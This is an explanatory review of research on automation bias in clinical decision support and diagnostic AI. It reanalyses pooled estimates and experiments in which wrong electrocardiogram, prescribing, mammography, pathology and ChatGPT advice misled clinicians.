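# Automation bias in clinical decision support and diagnostic AI

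## What automation bias is and what the 2012 review found

Clinical decision support systems are programs that give clinicians advice or alerts about a particular patient. Some apply fixed rules, for example to warn that two prescribed drugs interact, and others use artificial intelligence. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, recounts that researchers first described this bias in aviation and only later in medicine. An early definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement", or rule-of-thumb substitute, "for vigilant information seeking and processing".

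A commission error is following computer advice that is wrong. One example comes from Swedish primary care. Electrocardiographs, which trace the heart's electrical activity, often print an automatic interpretation with the tracing. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* reviewed the records of 988 patients whose printout reported one of these two rhythm disorders. The software was wrong in 89 of them. Primary care physicians left 36 of the wrong reports uncorrected, and 12 patients then received anticoagulants (drugs that hinder blood clotting) inappropriately.

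An omission error is missing a problem because the computer did not flag it. A typical case would be a radiologist missing a tumour on a mammogram because the detection software did not mark it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

Automation complacency overlaps with automation bias. It means poor monitoring of a system that usually works, and it is most likely when the system has a good record, the user has several tasks and the shift is nearly over. Either can cause omission errors. A case in PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* helps to separate them. A nurse taking a drug from an automated dispensing cabinet saw that the cabinet's screen disagreed with the patient's medication record, and followed the screen. The record was right. The patient should have had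 Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, but received long-acting diltiazem, a heart drug, and by the next morning had low blood pressure and a slow pulse. The nurse had noticed the discrepancy, so the error came from misjudging which source to trust rather than from poor monitoring.

Human-factors researchers had tended to expect automation bias when people do several tasks at once. In a later systematic review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) also found it in single tasks, typically diagnosis, where checking the computer's answer takes considerable effort.

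### Three comparisons

Physicians in the Swedish records who let a false report of atrial fibrillation stand might have misread those tracings anyway, so measuring the effect of the wrong advice requires a comparison. Researchers have used three: wrong advice against no advice, wrong advice against right advice, and each clinician's answer before the advice against the same clinician's answer after it.

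Comparing wrong advice with right advice tends to give the most dramatic numbers. Suppose that doctors read 60% of a set of tracings correctly on their own, 80% with a correct report beside the tracing and 50% with a wrong one. The gap between right and wrong advice is 30 points, but only 10 of those points are harm, the fall from 60 to 50. The other 20 are the benefit of a correct report, which the doctors with a wrong report never received. Write *u* for unaided accuracy, *r* for accuracy with right advice and *w* for accuracy with wrong advice:

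*r* − *w* = (*r* − *u*) + (*u* − *w*)

Only the last term measures the harm. Doctors who benefited from every correct report and ignored every incorrect one would still show a gap of 20 points, and they would look biased in a study with no unaided control (a group or condition in which clinicians decide without the software). Using the software's natural mistakes instead of planted ones creates another problem, because the tracings that the software gets wrong may also be harder for doctors.

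Comparing how doctors do with wrong advice and with no advice on the same cases isolates the harm from wrong advice. Whether the software is worth having also depends on how often it is wrong. With the invented figures above, a doctor gains 20 points from a right report and loses 10 from a wrong one, so the software helps on balance if it is right more than a third of the time.

The before-and-after comparison counts cases in which a clinician's answer was right before seeing the advice and wrong after it. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) called these cases negative consultations in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, a study of two diagnostic programs. The measure is useful because it excludes clinicians who were already wrong before seeing the advice. But people also change their answers on a second look without advice, so unless some participants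 answer twice unaided, researchers can't tell how many of the changes the software caused.

### The pooled estimate

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt brought these measures together in a systematic review in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* in 2012. They searched five databases between September 2009 and January 2010 and found 13,821 papers. After screening titles and abstracts, they had 467 left, of which they read 119 in full and kept 74. Only about 30 of the 74 concerned healthcare, and nearly half of those were on software that marks suspicious spots in medical images. About 26 concerned aviation. Few of the clinical papers were designed to study automation bias, and the relevant numbers were often in the results of papers about something else.

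A single rate of automation bias would be hard to derive from these studies. In one 1997 aviation experiment, the omission error rate was 55% and there were no commission errors, while in two others commission errors were more common. Results also varied among the image-detection studies. In four of them, inaccurate software lowered both the share of disease that readers found and the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared. In four others, readers found more disease and raised more false alarms. Three reported no automation bias, although it could have occurred.

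Goddard and colleagues pooled only four studies, all from healthcare. They judged these studies similar enough in design to combine, and each had a comparison group without the computer's advice. Three of the four involved electrocardiograms.

Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, gave 40 family physicians and general internists around Minneapolis ten short written cases based on real visits, each with an electrocardiogram tracing. Half of the doctors also had the computer's report. Those doctors agreed more often with the original clinical diagnosis and spent 15 seconds, or a quarter, less time reading each tracing. But they were also more likely to agree with the reported diagnosis when it was wrong. In 2003 Tsai and colleagues had 30 physicians read tracings with and without a computer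 interpretation, and found that wrong interpretations misled them too.

Southern's trial, *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), gave 105 residents (doctors in specialist training) the same tracing. Some also received a handout with a false computer report of acute ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The false report made no significant difference to how residents read the tracing, but 30% of those who received it recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of those without it. A study that scores only how doctors read the tracing can therefore miss the harm to their treatment decisions.

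*A Comparison of Medication Administrations Errors Using CPOE Orders vs. Handwritten Orders* (Sowan, Gaffoor and colleagues, 2006) differs from the other studies. It compared how well nurses caught errors with handwritten orders and with computerized physician order entry (CPOE), in which doctors type drug orders into a system.

| Study | Errors with wrong advice | Errors without it | Risk ratio | Weight |
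|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson and colleagues | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 | 43% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 | 34% |
| Sowan and colleagues | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 | 13% |
| Southern | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 | 10% |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 | 100% |

The risk ratio is the error rate with wrong advice divided by the error rate without it. The pooled risk ratio, which gives more weight to more precise studies, was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). This is the source of the claim that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The figure is credited to Lyell and Coiera in some later papers, but it comes from Goddard's review.

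The 26% is a relative increase, not the share of cases in which wrong advice misleads clinicians. In absolute terms, errors rose from 42 to 54 in every 100 decisions, so about a fifth of the 58 decisions that would have been right went wrong. The relative increase also depends on how hard the cases were. In the Minneapolis study, doctors without reports misread 70% of the tracings, so even if every doctor with a report had gone wrong, the error rate could not have been more than 1.43 times as high.

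The estimate should probably not include Sowan's study. The fuller version of that study seems to be *Impact of computerized orders for pediatric continuous drug infusions* (Sowan, Gaffoor and colleagues, 2010), in which nurses had to catch mistakes in the settings of infusion pumps. The computer produced a tidier order and gave no wrong advice. Removing the study hardly changes the estimate, which stays at 1.26 with an interval from 1.10 to 1.44.

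The row for Southern seems to count each resident twice, once for reading the tracing and once for choosing the treatment. The trial had 56 residents with the false report and 49 without, and the review's totals of 112 and 98 are exactly double. Without the treatment choices (17 and 5 recommendations for revascularization), 28 of 56 residents misread the tracing with the false report and 20 of 49 misread it without the report. Counting each resident once and excluding Sowan's study lowers the pooled ratio to about 1.22, with an interval from 1.06 to 1.40.

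Many of the observations also came from the same people. Tsai's 30 physicians supplied 360 readings. Hillson's totals of 63 and 57 would fit 21 and 19 doctors reading three misreported tracings each, and the 72 checks per condition in the Sowan row fit two each from the 36 nurses in the dissertation behind that work, *The effect of a computerized physician order entry system* (Sowan, 2006). Readings by one person resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number from different people. Goddard and colleagues nevertheless treated them as independent. Applying the standard formula for independent observations to the raw counts reproduces their weights and interval exactly. Treating the readings as independent makes the interval too narrow when each doctor worked either with reports or without them, as in Hillson's trial, but can make it too wide when the same person worked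 both ways, because that person's general skill cancels out. Even the worst case would not ruin the result, because the interval would reach 1, meaning no effect, only if the 834 observations carried as much information as fewer than about 250 independent ones.

The small number of tracings is harder to fix, because adding more doctors would not help. Southern's trial rests on one tracing, and Hillson's apparently rests on three that carried wrong reports. If the software's errors had been easier to spot, or more plausible, the ratio might well have been different, and the interval does not account for this. The direction of the effect is more certain, and a later electrocardiogram experiment supports it. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), a single correct suggestion raised readers' accuracy and a single incorrect one substantially reduced it. Readers' confidence was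 a poor guide to their accuracy.

### Switched answers

Four other studies in the review found rates of negative consultation between 6% and 11%. Friedman and colleagues found the lowest rate, with 6% of cases going from right to wrong and 12% from wrong to right. Westbrook and colleagues (2005) found 7%. In *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses* (2003), Berner, Maisiak and colleagues found negative consultations in 21 of 272 cases, or 8%. McKibbon and Fridsma (2006) found 11%.

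The top figure is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because the doctors were searching for information and no program was advising them about a patient. In *Clinician-selected Electronic Information Resources do not Guarantee Accuracy* (Preddie, 2008), 23 primary care physicians looked up 46 questions in sources they chose, including Google, the MEDLINE index of medical papers and the reference work UpToDate. Five answers went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Westbrook's participants also used an online search system. That leaves the two studies of diagnostic programs, whose figures were 6% and 8%.

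In a study by Berner and colleagues, 70 residents each worked through four difficult cases with a program called Quick Medical Reference. An answer counted as right if the true diagnosis appeared anywhere on a list of up to 20. Berner and colleagues pointed out that when someone drops a correct diagnosis, the program may have misled them, or they may have overlooked or misunderstood accurate output.

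The rates can also understate how often clinicians abandon a right answer, because they are percentages of all cases, including those where the first answer was wrong. In McKibbon's study, physicians answered 18 of 46 questions correctly before searching, then changed 5 of those 18 (28%) to wrong answers. In Westbrook's study, 29% of answers were right beforehand and 7% of all answers changed from right to wrong, which is about a quarter of the initially right ones.

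### What seemed to cause it

Goddard and colleagues also collected findings on causes from the 74 papers. Trust was the most studied cause, with about ten papers, though half of them dealt with complacency. The proposed mechanism is that people rely on the system when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. Three multitask experiments supported the role of self-confidence, as did one study in which physicians accepted a program's advice more readily when they were unsure of their own diagnosis.

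Eight papers addressed users' level of experience, with mixed results. Less experienced users followed wrong advice more often but also gained most from the software overall, and some experienced users made errors too. In one complacency experiment, familiarity with a particular system made people monitor it less carefully. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and left the question unsettled. Experienced clinicians seemed to gain less from AI support, but not consistently.

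Workload is the most intuitive of the causes, but the review found little evidence for it. One paper on automation bias itself and three on complacency supported the link, while in another experiment harder trials made people inspect the data more closely and perform better. There was even less evidence for time pressure, which a single paper suggested as a cause. The review's findings on remedies were about as sparse.

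Most of these papers also did not report the software's error rate, which ought to affect how much people trust it. Goddard set the error rate at 30% in a prescribing experiment with general practitioners.

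## Wrong advice about drugs and treatment

That prescribing experiment was part of Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012). Goddard asked 26 British general practitioners to prescribe for 20 short written patient cases on a website. For each case the doctor typed a prescription, rated their confidence in it, saw the program's advice and could then change the prescription. The advice was right in 14 of the 20 cases. Goddard chose this 70% accuracy rate because an aviation paper had suggested that people become more vigilant and stop making this kind of error when a system is less reliable than that. The study's information page warned the doctors that some answers might be incorrect.

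Goddard compared each doctor's answers before and after the advice. The share of right prescriptions rose from 50.4% (262 of 520) to 58.3% (303 of 520). Doctors corrected 68 wrong prescriptions and changed 27 right ones to wrong ones. Fifteen of the 26 doctors changed a right prescription to a wrong one at least once.

The 27 negative consultations make up 5.2% of all 520 cases, but the advice was right in 364 of those. They make up 17% of the 156 cases in which doctors saw wrong advice. If doctors started with a right prescription in about half of these 156 cases, as in the experiment as a whole, they had about 79 right prescriptions and changed about 34% of them to wrong ones.

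The 17% and the 34% are both based on the assumption that every switch from right to wrong followed wrong advice. Goddard makes the same assumption, though a doctor could in principle have changed a right prescription to a wrong one after right advice. The 34% is also based on the assumption that, before seeing the advice, doctors were equally accurate in the cases with right and wrong advice. That is reasonable because the program chose at random which cases got wrong advice, but chance could still have made the two groups somewhat unequal.

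By the same calculation, doctors began with a wrong prescription in about 181 of the 364 cases with right advice. They corrected 68 of these, or 38%, so they accepted wrong advice almost as readily as right advice. The program gave no reasons for its advice, and doctors could not reread the case after seeing it, so they had little to judge it by. Goddard blocked rereading to limit the effect of a second look, but some of the 27 switches may still have been second thoughts, since no doctors answered twice without advice.

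On these figures, right advice raised accuracy by 19 points and wrong advice lowered it by 17, so the program would have helped on balance if it was right at least about half the time. This assumes that doctors would follow a less accurate program just as often, which they might not.

Doctors were less confident in the prescriptions they went on to change (3.8 on a six-point scale, against 4.5 for the others). Those with more years of experience changed fewer answers, but they were no more accurate before or after the advice. Less experienced doctors and those who trusted the program more had more negative consultations, but neither difference was statistically significant, and with only 27 such consultations the study could have missed real differences. The four doctors who called the program unreliable afterwards had all changed some prescriptions after seeing its advice, and two had changed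 a right answer to a wrong one at least once.

The sample was small because few doctors responded. A mailing to 3,005 people brought 23 of them to the website, and Goddard had to drop a planned test of time pressure.

### Missing alerts and false alarms

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree used a simulated hospital prescribing system. It included an unaided control, which removes the doubt about whether people changed their answers because of the advice or simply on second thought. Each scenario gave a short patient history and a list of drugs to order, one of which was dangerous for that patient. Students were supposed to prescribe every drug except that one. A pharmacist rated one of the nine planted errors as potentially lethal, five as serious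 and three as significant.

The experiment had nine conditions, made by combining three kinds of software with three kinds of task:

- The alerts were correct, incorrect or switched off. Correct software warned about the dangerous drug and nothing else. Incorrect software gave no warning about the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. When the alerts were off, students knew it.
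- The task was short, short with an interruption, or long. Short scenarios had three drugs and six pieces of information in all, and long ones had eight drugs and 17 pieces of information. The interruption was a dose calculation that popped up while the student was viewing drug information.

Each student worked through one scenario in each condition, and the pairing of scenarios with conditions was random. This let Lyell and colleagues compare wrong advice with no advice on the same set of cases.

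| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe drug (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The gap in omission errors between correct and incorrect alerts is 69.5 points, of which 40.8 are the benefit of a correct alert and 28.7 are the harm of an incorrect one. For commission errors, almost the whole gap is harm, because students working alone seldom withheld the safe drug, so correct alerts had little to improve. If only missed dangers count, these alerts would do more good than harm when right more than about 41% of the time. If a wrongly withheld drug counts as much as a missed danger, they would have to be right about two thirds of the time.

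The students could catch the software's mistakes by checking the *Australian Medicines Handbook*, a standard reference built into the system, and their instructions told them always to do so. The instructions also described the alerts as "highly accurate" but occasionally wrong, when they were wrong in half of the scenarios with alerts. Students who believed this had some reason to trust an alert, though the instruction to check was just as clear. Students also sometimes rejected correct advice, which is called under-reliance. In 8.3% of scenarios with correct alerts, they overrode the warning and prescribed the dangerous drug, sometimes explaining that it was the patient's usual dose.

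*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) analysed the system's logs of which reference pages each student opened in the scenarios without interruptions. Students opened the page on the dangerous drug in 47% of unaided scenarios, but in only 15% of those with incorrect alerts. They opened the page 44% of the time when the software flagged the dangerous drug, and 49% of the time when it falsely flagged another drug, they opened that drug's page. The alerts seem to have steered students towards checking the flagged drug and away from the others.

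Students often made the wrong decision even after opening the right page. With incorrect alerts, 46% of the students who opened the page on the dangerous drug still prescribed it, compared with 83% of those who did not. The percentages were the same with false alarms, where 46% of students who looked up the safe drug still withheld it, compared with 83% of those who did not.

In 240 unaided scenarios, students caught the danger 127 times, 73 of them after opening the reference page. In 240 scenarios with incorrect alerts, they caught it 55 times, 20 of them after opening the page. The drop in catches made after opening the page therefore accounts for 53 of the 72 extra omission errors, about three quarters. Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that the reduced checking caused errors. The logs aren't enough to confirm this, because a student who already suspects a drug is more likely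 to look it up, but the steep fall in look-ups makes reduced checking a plausible explanation for much of the harm.

These percentages would not apply on a hospital ward. The students' average age was 24, and only seven of the 120 had any training in electronic prescribing. Every scenario contained a dangerous order, and students working alone missed about half of them, a far higher error rate than in practice. Doctors override many of the alerts they receive at work, so they would probably act on fewer false alarms than the students. It is harder to predict how often they would miss dangers that the system failed to flag. Experienced doctors should recognise more of them unaided, but people tend to watch a system less closely when it rarely fails.

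### Does harder checking mean more bias?

Lyell and Coiera proposed that automation bias depends on how hard it is to verify the computer's answer. They reviewed 40 studies, six of them in healthcare, and rated how hard verification was in each task. If they are right, longer drug lists and interruptions should have made the students more biased.

When the alerts were incorrect, students missed the dangerous drug in 79% of short scenarios and 75% of long ones, and withheld the safe drug in 69% of short scenarios and 64% of long ones. Interruptions did not significantly affect either kind of error.

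This is weak evidence against the proposal, because the long scenarios were hardly more difficult. Without alerts, students missed the danger in 48% of them, compared with 46% of the short ones. A longer list also barely makes a false alarm harder to check, since the student still has only one drug page to open. The length matters more when the software gives no warning, because the student then has to check the whole list. Students who used the reference spent about 34% of their time on it in short scenarios and 20% in long ones. With median task times of 2 minutes 45 seconds and 5 minutes 25 seconds, that is roughly a minute in each case, although the short scenarios had three drugs and the long ones had eight.

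The interruptions were also a weak test. Half-finished orders stayed on the screen, so the task was easy to resume. The interruption appeared only while a student was viewing drug information, so 36 of the 120 students never triggered it in the unaided condition, and the analysis excluded them.

Lyell and colleagues suggest that both the short and the long scenarios may have been complex enough to produce the bias in full. That would reconcile the results with the proposal, but the experiment had no easier condition to test this explanation. Another analysis of the same experiment found that students who missed the dangerous drug had a lower mental load than those who caught it. This is more consistent with students saving effort than with students being overwhelmed.

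Goddard's harder cases did not produce significantly more negative consultations than the medium ones. But doctors started with fewer right answers in the harder cases, so fewer could change to wrong ones, and advice about a harder case is not necessarily harder to check. The proposal still rests mainly on a pattern across very different tasks, and few of the studies in the review reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control. A better test would keep the case the same and vary only the number of steps needed to check the advice.

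### False labels and learning from results

Neither the general practitioners nor the students found out what happened to their patients. In ordinary practice doctors often do, and this might teach them that a program is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether it does in two experiments, one with 105 physicians and one with 118. They recruited the physicians through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and relied on self-reports of their profession.

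The physicians imagined treating a rare, invented disease with a drug still in development. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had.

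After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The right rating was 50 for both groups, because the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70% and Vinas and colleagues defined effectiveness as that difference in percentage points. In the second experiment, patients recovered 70% of the time with or without the drug, so the right rating was 0.

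| Experiment | AI label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Right rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

This design compares how the same physicians handled two groups of patients who differed only in their label. The differences in ratings, 18.5 and 20.4 points, should have been zero, so they measure the effect of the labels. But no physicians worked without labels, so the experiments can't show how much of the remaining error came from the AI. Earlier psychological research found that people overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, so the high ratings for the useless drug aren't by themselves evidence of automation bias.

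Some physicians may also have understood the scale as asking how often the drug seemed to work, and so not subtracted the recoveries that would have happened anyway. In both experiments about 70% of treated patients recovered, and the average ratings for patients labelled highly sensitive were close to 70. Even if physicians read the scale this way, they should have given the two groups the same rating.

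It was reasonable for the physicians to follow the labels at first, because they had no experience of the disease and no other information about the patients, and nobody had told them that the AI was untested. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour could be appropriate deference to a support system rather than bias. But the physicians failed to learn from the outcomes. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 with the other label, and about 70% of each group recovered. Physicians still rated the drug as more effective for the first group, and gave the AI's classification an average of 3.65 out of 5 for reliability.

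Each physician saw 60 patients, but with only 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone could easily make the recovery rates differ by 20 points or more. A physician who started out trusting the labels could therefore have kept some of that trust without ignoring the results. But chance differences for and against the labels should roughly cancel out over 105 physicians, so they can't explain the average gap in ratings.

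A rival explanation is that the physicians made the labels look accurate by treating more of the patients labelled highly sensitive. In the first experiment, the treatment rates imply that about 65% of these patients recovered, compared with 48% of the others, because more of them got the drug. A physician who counted recoveries without separating treated from untreated patients would have concluded that the AI was right. In the second experiment, about 70% of each group recovered, so overall recovery rates could not have misled anyone about the labels. But the average physician saw about 16 treated patients recover in the high-sensitivity group and 8 in the other, so a physician who remembered mainly the drug's successes could have thought it worked better in the first group.

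The correlations partly fit this explanation. Physicians who treated more of the patients labelled as having low sensitivity also rated the drug higher for them (correlations of 0.40 and 0.57 in the two experiments). The correlations were weaker for patients labelled highly sensitive (0.15 and 0.23), and only the second was statistically significant. But physicians who came to believe the drug worked could also have given it more often as a result. Showing physicians a fixed series of patients, with equal treatment rates under both labels, would help to separate the effect of treatment rates on beliefs from the effect of beliefs on treatment rates.

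Under either explanation, the labels would harm patients when the drug works. If the physicians in the first experiment had treated everyone, there would have been between six and seven additional recoveries among the 30 patients labelled as having low sensitivity, and fewer than two among the other 30.

Vinas and colleagues had expected physicians who liked AI, or thought this system reliable, to follow the labels more closely. They asked about these views only in the first experiment, and found no significant relationship with treatment decisions. The questions came after the task, and the answers reflected only what physicians were willing or able to report. But in an earlier study, the same team had found the same pattern among members of the public without saying that an AI had produced the labels. The physicians may have been deferring to an official-looking classification, and might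 have done the same if a human specialist had supplied it.

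## Wrong advice about diagnosis, from mammograms to language models

Radiologists sum up a mammogram with a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggested categories. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers supplied them. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

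| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment didn't measure their accuracy without one. The gap between their accuracy with right and wrong suggestions therefore combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. The wrong suggestions almost certainly did some harm, because otherwise the least experienced radiologists would have been right only 20% of the time on their own. The larger gap in that group is harder to interpret. All three groups scored about 80% with right suggestions, but the least experienced would presumably have scored lower than the others unaided. They probably gained more from right suggestions,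 which would explain part of their larger gap.

A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries) on 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones. Experience seems to protect readers from being misled by false alarms, but each figure comes from only about three people.

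Experience may offer less protection when the software misses something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study in which ten readers of screening mammograms assessed 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. Readers caught a median of 71% of these cancers unaided and 39% with the tool.

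The same readers did better when the tool raised false alarms. On 14 healthy mammograms with false marks, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the tool. The tool put a suspicion score on each mark, and low scores may have reassured them. On one healthy mammogram, six of the ten readers saw something suspicious when unaided, but only two did when the tool's marks had scores of 35% or less. Readers may instead have become less inclined to suspect cancer between the two rounds, which would explain both the missed cancers and the extra healthy cases cleared. This can't be ruled out because every reader worked unaided first and with the tool second.

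Eye-tracking recorded 0.44 fixations per second when readers viewed images of cancers the tool had missed, only slightly below the 0.47 recorded when they read unaided. Many may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it, just as some of the Australian medical students opened the right reference page and still prescribed the dangerous drug. But these rates are averages over whole images and could hide a larger difference at the tumour itself.

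### Pathologists and a working AI

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, also used a real AI that made its own mistakes. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because most of the images came from datasets it had not been trained on.

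The AI reduced the experts' mean error from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. To count negative consultations, Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing, and scored an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right switched to the wrong side in agreement with the AI. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong switched to the right side in agreement with it.

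On the question of whether a sample was fit for sequencing, switching towards the AI's answer did slightly more harm than good, although a difference of nine could easily be due to chance. This is compatible with the smaller average error. Suppose the true figure is 30%, the expert first says 45% and the AI says 22%. If the expert then settles on 24%, the error shrinks from 15 points to 6, but the answer about fitness goes from right to wrong.

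Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% rate fits the 6% to 11% range in Goddard's review. The agreement doesn't mean much, because such rates depend partly on how often the software is wrong. The experts may also have made some of the 38 switches even without the software's advice, since estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal and no experts made both estimates unaided.

The same problem affects the paper's measure of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has seen. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. But the AI's estimate would have some weight even if the experts had ignored it, because both it and the expert's second look depend on the true figure. The AI's weight was lower when its estimates were poor but did not disappear, so the AI probably did have some influence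 on the experts. That influence was not necessarily excessive, since averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is good practice and would give each a weight of 0.5.

Time pressure made less difference than the paper's summary suggests. The experts made half of their estimates against a ten-second countdown, which applied to 19 of the 38 negative consultations. The mean error in the negative consultations was larger with the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as more severe bias. With so few cases and such widely scattered errors, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. There is better evidence that experts relied on the AI more when hurried. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate, they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it. Reliance fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-step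 scale of years in the field.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

Doctors can easily compare a mark on a mammogram or a percentage with their own impression, but a language model gives a whole argument for a diagnosis, which takes more work to check. In the summer of 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan to test how doctors deal with such advice when it is wrong. They published it in *NEJM AI* in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

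The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and conventional sources, and were free to ignore both. Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's original recommendations, which contained no errors. The other 22 received versions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six vignettes.

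Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group an answer came from. They graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with flawed advice averaged 73.3% and the group with error-free advice 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the flawed-advice group and 90.5% in the other group.

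These averages understate the effect of an error, because the flawed-advice group received sound advice on three of the six vignettes. If both groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the other three was twice the average, about 23 points on the raw scores or 28 after adjustment. The flawed-advice group would then have scored about 62% on the vignettes with planted errors. Doubling would overstate the effect if physicians who spotted an error also came to distrust the sound advice and lost marks on those vignettes.

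According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the planted errors affected only those who consulted it, the raw gap among them was closer to 33 points.

Like the mammography experiment, though, Qazi's trial had no unaided control group, so some of the gap is the benefit of error-free advice. That benefit might be small. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on difficult vignettes with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. Those physicians had no training in using the model, however, and trained physicians may benefit more from good advice. Qazi's trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

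### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that a result like this occurs because false information misleads people whatever its source. If they are right, doctors would have done just as badly if a senior colleague had made the same errors, and "automation bias" is the wrong explanation.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians in the United States and Canada eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and diagnostic advice. Of the physicians, 138 were radiologists and 127 worked in internal or emergency medicine. The advice was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts had prepared all of it, but some participants read that it came from an AI and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

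Physicians were much less accurate when the advice was inaccurate, under either label. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The label had no significant effect on either group's diagnoses. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they were no better at resisting its mistakes.

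This supports the objection but doesn't prove that the source is irrelevant. Gaube and colleagues' estimates of how much the label changed the gap between accurate and inaccurate advice are imprecise. The gap could have been about 40% smaller under one label than under the other among radiologists, and about 60% smaller among the other physicians (in log-odds, the units of their statistical model). The experiment does show that wrong advice can mislead doctors even when it doesn't come from a machine.

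The study by Gaube and colleagues also had no control condition in which physicians read the X-rays without advice. The researchers called physicians "susceptible" if they misdiagnosed both cases that came with inaccurate advice, which 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians did. Some of them would have misread those X-rays without the advice. Another 28% of radiologists and 17% of the other physicians rejected all the inaccurate advice they saw.

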